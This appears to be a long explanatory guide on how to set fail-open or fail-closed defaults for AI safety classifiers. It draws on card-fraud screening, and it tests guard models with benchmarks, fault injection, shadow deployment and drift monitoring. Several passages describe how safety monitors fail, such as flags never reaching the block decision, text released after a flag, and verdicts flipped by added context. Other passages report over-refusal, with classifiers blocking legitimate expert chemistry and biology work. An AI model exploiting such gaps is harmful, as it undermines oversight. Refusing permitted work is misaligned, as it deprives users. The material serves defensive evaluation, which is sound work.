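The shop now declines far fewer payments of either size, and it checks large ones at a much lower level of suspicion. At a 4% chance of fraud, the expected cost is about $39 for approving the $1,000 order, about $58 for declining it, and about $7 for asking for authentication.

The profit margin matters as much as the price. A software company with a 90% margin loses little when a thief downloads a copy. With the other figures unchanged, and ignoring any penalty for frequent disputes, the company should approve a $1,000 order unless the chance of fraud is above 89%.

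Thieves seem to prefer larger payments. According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, fraud made up 0.033% of card payments by value in 2024 but only about 0.015% by number, so the average fraudulent card payment was about twice as large as the average card payment. A shop that ignored the amount when screening payments would be too lenient on large ones, where fraud costs it most.

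### When the bank doesn't answer

A card payment normally needs the issuing bank's approval. If the bank's systems are down, the card network decides on its behalf, which is called stand-in processing (STIP). Every bank that issues Visa cards has this backup and sets its own rules for it in advance, according to the Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing*. *STIP rules*, a guide from Paymentology, which processes payments for card issuers, describes limits on the size, number and type of payments. These limits often differ from the normal ones because approving payments without the bank is riskier.

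Stand-in processing is a form of failing open, but the limits cap the bank's losses. If the rules allow three payments of up to $50 on each card during an outage, a thief can take at most $150 per stolen card. A thousand stolen cards could cost the bank $150,000, however long the outage lasts, and the bank can calculate this figure in advance.

The rules can also be so strict that the system fails closed. Visa's *Smarter STIP*, which describes the network's newer stand-in service, gives two examples from early 2019. During an eight-hour outage at a Canadian processor, the stand-in rules declined all 600,000 payments. During a three-hour outage at a large Latin American bank, they approved only 49%. Visa puts the approval rate at 67% in stand-in processing, compared with 93% when banks are available. It considers the banks' rules overly conservative. If those rates apply to the 101 million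 payments that Visa says arrive during outages each year, the rules refused about 26 million that the banks would have approved.

In October 2020, Visa introduced a model that uses each card's history to predict what the bank would have decided. Its predictions match the banks' decisions more than 95% of the time, but a system that approved every payment would match them 93% of the time. If the model approves the same share of payments as the banks and matches exactly 95% of their decisions, it approves about 36% of the payments they would have declined.

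Many declined payments are not fraud, because most declines are for reasons such as a low balance or an activity limit. Visa's model helped during one European bank's outage, when approvals rose by more than 30% for remote purchases and 20% for purchases in person. Visa gives no fraud losses for that outage, so the cost of the extra approvals is unclear. Mastercard's *Stand-In Authorization* deals with the balance problem more directly by letting banks share a spending limit for each card before an outage.

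An AI company could copy the idea by allowing each account a few requests, but no risky tool calls, while the safety classifier is down. This would work well against spam, where the harm grows with the number of messages, but would do little against someone who needs only one dangerous answer.

### Earning the right to skip a check

The EU normally requires strong customer authentication for online payments. Customers have to prove who they are in two ways, such as with a password and a phone, or a phone and a fingerprint. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets a payment provider skip this step for payments that it scores as low-risk, up to an amount that depends on its fraud rate:

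| Largest payment that can skip authentication | Highest permitted fraud rate, cards | Highest permitted fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The provider must also analyse each payment in real time and find no warning signs, such as unusual spending, malware or a strange location. A doubtful payment therefore still gets the second check. A provider that meets these conditions may clear a payment based on its own risk score, as the first stage of a clear-or-escalate cascade does.

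The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of that type over 90 days. It counts fraud even when the provider recovered the money. Suppose a provider handles €100 million in remote card payments over 90 days, of which €45,000 is fraudulent. Its rate is 0.045%, so it can skip authentication for payments of up to €250.

If fraud rises to €70,000, the provider must notify its supervisor immediately. If the rate stays above 0.06% for a second quarter, the provider loses the exemption for payments above €100. It can use the higher limit again after one quarter at or below 0.06%, once it has given the supervisor evidence of the lower rate. An auditor checks the method and the reported rates at least once a year. The auditor must come from outside the company in the first year and at least every third year after that.

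This is a better basis for failing open than a provider's confidence in its classifier, because the permission grows as the provider's results improve and the provider loses it under conditions set in advance.

One weakness of the measure is that it averages payments that skipped authentication with payments that didn't. In the example, €10 million of the payments might have skipped it and accounted for €40,000 of the fraud, a rate of 0.4%. The other €90 million would then account for €5,000, and the overall rate would still qualify for the €250 limit. Providers have to record the fraud rate under each exemption separately, and supervisors can ask for it, but the limits in the table apply to the average. An AI company that adopted a similar rule should measure harm in the traffic that skips the second check.

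EBA guidance also confirms that a provider's own fraud rate has to meet the limit but the rate of the other provider in the payment doesn't, partly because neither is expected to know the other's rate.

These rates and amounts still apply, but the EU is replacing the law behind them. The agreed text, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps an exemption based on risk analysis and leaves the details to the EBA, including how to calculate fraud rates and divide them between the banks on each side of a payment. The EBA would have a year after the regulation enters into force to submit its draft.

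*Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) explains that the Council adopted its position on October 29, 2026, by 27 votes to 0, and that Parliament still has to vote. Finologee, which sells compliance software, expects most of the regulation to apply 21 months after it enters into force. Even if the EU published the regulation in January 2027, most of it would not apply until about November 2028.

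The new text also covers missing verdicts. The payer's provider would have to screen a payment for fraud before carrying it out, and the payee's provider would have to screen it before releasing the money. If the payer's provider couldn't show that both did so, it would have to refund the payer, unless the payer acted fraudulently. A bank could still let payments through while its screening was down, but would do so at its own expense.

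### Authentication can't catch everything

The second check, strong authentication, seems to work well for cards. The EBA and ECB found lower fraud rates on card payments with strong authentication than on those without it. The card fraud rate was about 17 times higher than for domestic payments when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the requirement may not apply. Cross-border payments differ in other ways, so authentication probably explains only part of that gap.

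For credit transfers, by contrast, there is more fraud among authenticated payments, probably because providers authenticate the riskier and larger ones. The same selection problem affects any comparison of flagged and unflagged requests to an AI system, because the requests that get an extra check were more dangerous to begin with.

Fraudsters also get past the check by manipulating the payer, for example by posing as the bank and persuading a customer to send money. The customer's password and fingerprint are genuine, so authentication succeeds. More than half of the fraud in credit transfers, by value, now involves this kind of manipulation, according to the Banque de France's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025). In it, the EBA and ECB say that such fraud is rising and will need new countermeasures. OpenAI's and Anthropic's identity checks likewise can't establish what a verified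 user intends.

### What declined payments hide

When a shop accepts a fraudulent payment, the cardholder usually disputes the charge, and the shop learns of the fraud. If the shop declines a payment, there is nothing to dispute, so it never learns whether it turned away a thief or a customer. This is known as the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases get a label.

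Strict defaults make it hard to detect legitimate payments that were declined. Suppose a shop declines all orders from one region after a wave of fraud. The fraud may end a month later, but the shop will have no accepted orders from the region to show that it has. Retraining its classifier on accepted payments won't correct for the change, because that data has the same gap.

This also makes false declines hard to count. Visa's figures from around 2020 give only a loose upper limit. Banks decline about 7% of payments, only a small portion of them for suspected fraud, so false declines for suspected fraud must be well below 7%.

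A rough calculation suggests that genuine payments declined as suspected fraud could greatly outnumber missed frauds. Banks decline about 700 of every 10,000 payments. If one in ten of these is declined for suspected fraud, that is 70 payments. In the European data, about 1.5 frauds per 10,000 card payments are missed. Even if banks stop ten frauds for each one they miss, only 15 of the 70 declined payments are fraudulent and the other 55 are genuine, compared with 1.5 missed frauds. The one-in-ten share is a guess, and the calculation combines worldwide and European figures.

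### Letting a few suspicious payments through

A shop can measure its false declines by accepting a small random share of the payments it would normally block and waiting to see which ones cardholders dispute. It then weights each result by the number of blocked payments it represents. In this invented example, a shop receives 100,000 orders of $20 and would normally block 2,000 of them:

| Score | Normally blocked | Share released | Released | Fraudulent | Each one represents | Estimated frauds | Estimated genuine orders |
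|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 to 84 | 1,500 | 10% | 150 | 45 | 10 | 450 | 1,050 |
| 85 to 99 | 500 | 4% | 20 | 14 | 25 | 350 | 150 |
| Total | 2,000 | | 170 | 59 | | 800 | 1,200 |

The shop learns that about 60% of its blocks are mistakes. Without the weights, the estimate would be 65% (111 of 170), because the shop released more of the milder cases. If the 98,000 orders it accepts as usual include 100 frauds, it can also estimate that its threshold catches 800 of 900 frauds (89%) and blocks 1.2% of genuine orders.

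These results could change the default. Given the costs worked out above, the shop should decline a $20 order only if the chance of fraud is above 75%. The estimated chance is 30% for the lower scores and 70% for the higher ones, so the shop should ask customers in both groups to authenticate instead. The 70% estimate is imprecise, since 14 frauds out of 20 are consistent with a true share from about 48% to 85%.

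The experiment is cheap, with a net cost of about $800. The shop loses $2,006 to the 59 frauds but gains $1,221 from the 111 genuine customers it would have turned away. It should make the random choice once for each card, so that a thief can't keep retrying a card until an order goes through.

Stripe may be doing something similar. For a small subset of payments, it changes the risk score it reports to measure its false-positive rate and recall and to develop later models. If the changed score falls below the shop's threshold, a payment that Radar would have blocked goes through, and Stripe can see what happens. Stripe doesn't give the size of the subset or the error rates it finds.

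Random release would be reckless if a single miss could be catastrophic. Suppose an AI company would normally refuse 10,000 requests about dangerous pathogens, and one in 1,000 comes from somebody planning an attack. If it answers a random 1% of them, it has about a 10% chance of helping at least one attacker, and weighting the results afterwards doesn't reduce that risk.

The company might also learn very little from answering, because nobody would report how they used the answer. If it answered 100 such requests and heard nothing more, it couldn't conclude that all 100 were harmless. It would do better to have experts read a sample of the refused requests.

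### How fraud losses differ from AI misuse

Fraud on a card can't exceed the card's limit, and banks can lower that limit when they are less sure. Card fraud across the EU and its closest neighbours came to €1.3 billion in 2024, made up of many separate losses. One more mistake adds only one more payment to that total, whereas the damage from help with a biological weapon has no comparable limit.

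Fraud victims can also be reimbursed, which works like insurance, but the coverage is far from complete. Customers bore 38% of the losses from card fraud in 2024 and about 85% of those from credit transfer fraud. Their share of card losses ranged from 12% in some countries to more than 87% in others. A bank that passes most of its losses to customers has less reason to worry about fraud it fails to catch, so it may prefer a screening threshold that is too lenient for those customers.

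Victims also tend to report card fraud quickly, so the EU can base an exemption on each quarter's losses. But a hacked company may never find out that the attacker used an AI model, let alone which one.

Some AI misuse, such as writing fake product reviews or spam, is closer to payment fraud because each instance does limited harm, the site that receives it can often remove it, and sites that fight spam could report what they catch to the AI company. For these requests, an operator could reasonably allow a small random share of those it would otherwise block, or relax the default while measured harm stays low.

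## Testing the default before and after deployment

A published score for a safety classifier usually measures the classifier alone. The default is part of the system around it, so an operator has to test the classifier and that system together.

### Why accuracy and F1 aren't enough

If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a system that allows everything is 99.99% accurate. F1 avoids this problem by ignoring the benign requests that the classifier correctly allows:

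F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

Classifiers with very different error rates can have the same F1. On a test set of 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, suppose one classifier catches 90 and wrongly flags 20, while another catches 78 and wrongly flags 4. Both have an F1 of 0.857. On a million real requests, 100 of them harmful, the first would flag about 200,000 benign requests and miss 10 harmful ones. The second would flag about 40,000 and miss 22.

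Reporting recall alone is also inadequate, because a model that flagged everything would reach 100%. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compares 14 guard models on 79,331 samples and treats recall as the critical measure. The best model reached 84%.

None of these scores changes when the operator switches the default. In this invented test, the classifier scores 1,000 harmful and 100,000 benign requests:

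| Classifier's verdict | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly allow | 60 | 96,900 |
| Ambiguous band | 140 | 2,500 |
| Clearly block | 795 | 500 |
| No verdict | 5 | 100 |

The same verdicts give four different systems:

| Default in the band | Default with no verdict | Harmful requests allowed | Benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | 20.5% | 0.5% |
| Open | Closed | 20.0% | 0.6% |
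| Closed | Open | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| Closed | Closed | 6.0% | 3.1% |

A useful test report therefore includes:

- Both error rates for the whole system, at the thresholds it actually uses.
- The share of harmful and benign requests in the ambiguous band.
- What happens to requests in the band, such as how many get a weaker model or a human review, and how many experts consider harmful.
- The share of requests without a verdict, by cause, and the longest continuous outage.
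- How many blocked users appeal and how many of them succeed. The success rate alone is hard to interpret if few users appeal, as at YouTube in 2020.

An operator can use these figures to check whether the default is worth the harm it causes. At 100 harmful requests per million, the band in the example contains 14 harmful requests and about 25,000 benign ones, so failing closed there is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 1,800 times as bad as a wrong block.

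### Error rates for different kinds of traffic

As in the earlier example with specialists, a low average can hide a group of users whom the system blocks constantly. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested an early version of Anthropic's classifiers, trained to block help with chemical weapons:

| Test material | Effect of the classifiers |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random conversations from Anthropic's app | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points |
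| 1,000 chemistry-related queries from a public collection of chats | Blocked 3.4% that the main model had not refused |
| Basic chemistry questions from the MMLU exam | 1.5% false positives |
| Expert chemistry questions from the GPQA exam | 26% false positives |

If expert chemistry made up 0.1% of traffic, blocking 26% of it would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the overall rate.

Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives under set limits. The limits applied to ordinary chats and to harmless prompts that look harmful, but not to expert chemistry questions. An operator could add a separate limit for each important group, though a stricter set of limits usually means more missed attacks. The researchers found that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer chemistry questions at the same level of robustness.

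Miss rates need the same breakdown, as Llama Guard 3's poor results on prompt injections in *What Can Be Enforced?* illustrate.

A tester can keep the task the same and vary only the risk, to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the danger. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) does this with 47 groups of three protein-design prompts. In one group, the three prompts ask for a protein that binds to a human protein, a tuberculosis protein and a bacterial toxin on a US control list, respectively. The 19 tested models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the prompts. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by overall refusal rate but was the best at refusing the dangerous versions more often than the harmless ones.

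Nine of the 18 frontier models also gave hedged but partly useful answers to some of the most dangerous prompts. A test that records only "refused" or "answered" has no category for these. An operator who uses limited answers or fallback needs to grade how much help the user received.

### Two guardrail comparisons from 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* tests guard models and moderation services on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. The main result is each model's average F1, reported with recall, response time and specificity (the share of safe prompts allowed). Artificial Analysis partnered with NVIDIA, whose models were in the test, but says it conducted the analysis independently.

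Recall and specificity are more useful than the average F1, because F1 also depends on how common harm is in each dataset. About 7% of the prompts in the ToxicChat dataset are toxic, while 44% of those in XSTest are unsafe. A classifier that caught 90% of harmful prompts and flagged 5% of benign ones in both datasets would have an F1 of 0.70 on ToxicChat and 0.92 on XSTest. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, the same classifier's F1 would be 0.004.

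The test also converts every answer into "safe" or "unsafe", which removes the ambiguous band. It measures response time with one request running at a time, so it doesn't show how often a busy classifier would time out. It covers only prompts, but *SoK* (2025), another comparison of guardrails, found much lower false-positive rates when the same guard model could also read the main model's output.

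LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, ran a narrower test of six guard models. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports their results on 33 tasks that conceal a biological hazard and 40 based on legitimate research. Llama Guard 4 caught the most hazards, 25 of 33, but refused 22 of the 40 legitimate tasks. It was therefore right on 43 of the 73 tasks, compared with 40 for a guard that allowed everything.

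Mistral's Shieldstral gives a score instead of a label, so an operator could in principle adjust the threshold. But if you picked one hazardous and one legitimate task at random, Shieldstral would give the hazardous one the higher score only 41% of the time. No threshold or default can make good use of scores that tend to rank legitimate tasks above hazardous ones. When given long genetic sequences, WildGuard sometimes repeated a meaningless line instead of giving a verdict, so the outcome would have depended on the operator's default for missing verdicts.

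The test is hard for these models. Most of them screen for weapons in general, and they can't open files or run tools, so LatchBio had to paste sequence files into the prompts. The results also cover only one layer of protection.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and agent software on the larger set of tasks from which LatchBio drew its own. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Most refused legitimate tasks more often than hazardous ones, probably because the filters responded to alarming words in the request, while the hazards were in the attached data.

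Of 5,136 runs, 509 produced no usable result. The researchers counted these as not blocked, which is a fail-open scoring rule. Counting them as blocked would have raised the overall refusal rate by about ten percentage points, so anyone comparing two benchmarks should check how each treats missing results.

### What a small sample can establish

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics. The lack of statistics matters particularly for miss rates, because real examples of dangerous requests are scarce.

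For yes-or-no results, the Wilson interval works well even with few cases. With a measured error rate p, n cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs from the lower to the upper value of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Anthropic's test of auto mode had nine misses in 52 cases, for which this formula gives the earlier range of 9% to 30%. A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), fails when there are no errors, because it gives a range from zero to zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. In their simulations with 100 questions, the simpler formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

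If a test finds no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. This bound approximates the earlier Neyman–Pearson formula.

| Misses | Cases | Measured miss rate | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0% | Up to about 10% |
| 0 | 300 | 0% | Up to about 1% |
| 9 | 52 | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| 90 | 520 | 17% | 14% to 21% |

Repeating a test case provides less information than adding a new one. Wintermute and colleagues ran each of their 46 hazardous tasks three times, but those 138 runs are less informative than runs of 138 different tasks would be.

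These ranges also cover only sampling error. If the test cases are easier than real ones, the measured error rate will be too low, and a larger sample won't correct it. *Measuring the Permission Gate* reports a significantly higher miss rate for auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, partly because the agent could do damage through file edits that the classifier never reviewed.

Many operators use a language model to label test cases, which adds its own errors. Arawjo warns that even close agreement between the model and human labellers doesn't make the model's labels safe to analyse directly. A simple correction uses a random sample that people have also labelled:

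corrected rate = model's rate on all cases + (human rate − model's rate, both on the sample)

Suppose a model labels 8% of 10,000 requests in the ambiguous band as harmful. In a random sample of 400 of those requests, the model also labels 8% as harmful, but people label 5%. The corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 5%, and its uncertainty depends heavily on the 400 human labels.

### Scoring real traffic without acting on it

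In a shadow deployment, a new classifier scores live requests while the existing system still makes the decisions. *Shadow Deployment*, from the documentation for the rule-testing tool ezrules, distinguishes this from backtesting, which uses stored records of past events. Shadow results show how many current requests the new classifier would flag, how many would fall in the ambiguous band, and how often it would time out.

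If harm is rare, the flag rate is also a good estimate of the false-positive rate. The classifier in Cunningham and colleagues' shadow deployment would have refused 0.05% of traffic, or 500 requests per million. If 100 requests per million were harmful, at most 100 of those refusals could have been correct, so the false-positive rate would have been between 0.04% and 0.05%.

Developers learn much less about misses from shadow deployment, because nobody labels the requests that the classifier clears. Reviewers can examine cases where the old and new classifiers disagree, but this won't reveal anything that both miss. Cunningham and colleagues measured misses separately, by paying people to attack the system.

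Shadow mode also doesn't show how people would react to the new classifier. Its blocks aren't enforced, so testers can't see whether a biologist would rephrase a refused question or leave, or how an attacker would try to work around a block. The traffic may also differ from what the classifier would receive after deployment. If the new classifier would have ended a conversation at the third message, the user carries on in shadow mode and may generate ten more flags. When the old classifier blocks a prompt, the new one has no answer to check.

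To observe these reactions, the operator has to apply the new version to a small share of accounts and compare their retries, appeals and departures with those of the other accounts. Each account should stay on one version so that users can't retry a request on the other. This is a reasonable way to test a stricter default, but testing a looser one carries the same risk as randomly releasing blocked cases.

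### Breaking the classifier on purpose

A system can fail to act on a classifier's correct result. In *Monitor-Validity Failures*, Liao (2026) confirmed 18 cases, across 11 groups of software projects, in which safety information did not reach the decision that depended on it. In one, a detector in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails correctly reported a match, but the software allowed the text because that result was never connected to the instruction to block. Sharma and colleagues found a similar fault during their own tests, when one attacker's apparent breakthrough depended on a bug that released up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged the answer.

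Fault injection looks for such problems by causing failures deliberately. An operator can do it in a test copy of the system:

1. Write down what should happen under each fault.
2. Prepare two harmless test messages, a plain one that the classifier always allows and a marked one that it always blocks. Send both while everything works.
3. Introduce one fault and send both messages again, along every route that real requests take.
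4. Record what got through, what the user saw and what the system logged.
5. Remove the fault and check that normal service returns.

| Fault | How to cause it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier stopped | Shut it down or revoke its access key | The request bypasses the default, or the whole product crashes |
| Classifier slow | Hold its reply until after the time limit | The user sees text before the verdict arrives |
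| Malformed reply | Cut the reply short, or return "maybe" | The program treats an unfamiliar word as "allow" |
| Missing score | Delete the score from an otherwise valid reply | The program fills in zero |
| Lost flag | Return a valid "block" verdict | The log shows a flag, but the request goes through |

For *PolicyGuard*, the correct outcome in every row is a block. A system that fails open should let the request through and record why for the first four faults, but should still block it for the last.

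If both messages get through, the system failed open, and if neither does, it failed closed. If only the marked one is blocked, either a backup classifier took over or the fault never took effect, and the operator should be able to tell which from the log. The operator should also check that the user sees a notice about a technical problem instead of an accusation, and that the account record has no new flag.

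The test is worth repeating after every software upgrade. Liao compared different kinds of test on five of the 18 failures, and ordinary functional tests passed in all five. The marked text also has to be only in the field being tested. Some of the failures occurred because an application had begun to accept images or a new type of request while the classifier still read only the old message field. A test message with the marked text in both the old and new fields would have been blocked, hiding the gap.

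### Watching for drift

Both error rates can change after launch even if nobody modifies the classifier. tianpan.co's *The Precision-Recall Tradeoff Hiding Inside Your AI Safety Filter* (2026) points out that a filter can start missing new kinds of abuse and blocking new kinds of legitimate use while its benchmark score stays high.

The cheapest warning comes from the scores themselves. An operator can record each day what share of requests falls in each tier and in the ambiguous band, separately for each product, language and major group of users. A common summary of the change is the population stability index:

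PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Rare tiers need their own alarms because the index can stay below 0.1, which usually counts as stable, even when a rare tier doubles. Suppose the shares for "none", "low", "medium" and "high" move from 97%, 2%, 0.9% and 0.1% to 95%, 3%, 1.8% and 0.2%. The index is only about 0.01, but with a million requests a day, the "high" tier has grown from 1,000 requests to 2,000. Chance alone would rarely move it by more than about 60.

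To narrow down the cause of a change in the scores, the operator can rescore a fixed set of old requests every day. If their scores change too, something in the classifier or the software around it has changed. If they don't, the traffic has probably changed, and people need to label a sample to find out whether the new requests are attacks or legitimate work.

Several events should trigger a review of the threshold without waiting for an alarm:

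- A new version of the classifier or the main model. Weidener and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 distinguished dangerous prompts from harmless ones 65% less well than earlier versions did, with no improvement in detecting dangerous ones.
- A change in what the classifier reads. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports that adding even one harmless, irrelevant document to the context could reverse a guard model's verdict.
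- A new product, language or group of customers.
- A newly discovered way around the classifier, or a rise in the share of appeals that succeed.
- A change in the costs of mistakes, for example because the fallback model has become more capable or because agents can now take actions that nobody can undo.

In the review, the operator should repeat the tests on the same labelled cases as before and add new ones from the traffic that changed. If the operator replaces all the old cases at once, it can't tell whether the system got worse or the test got harder.
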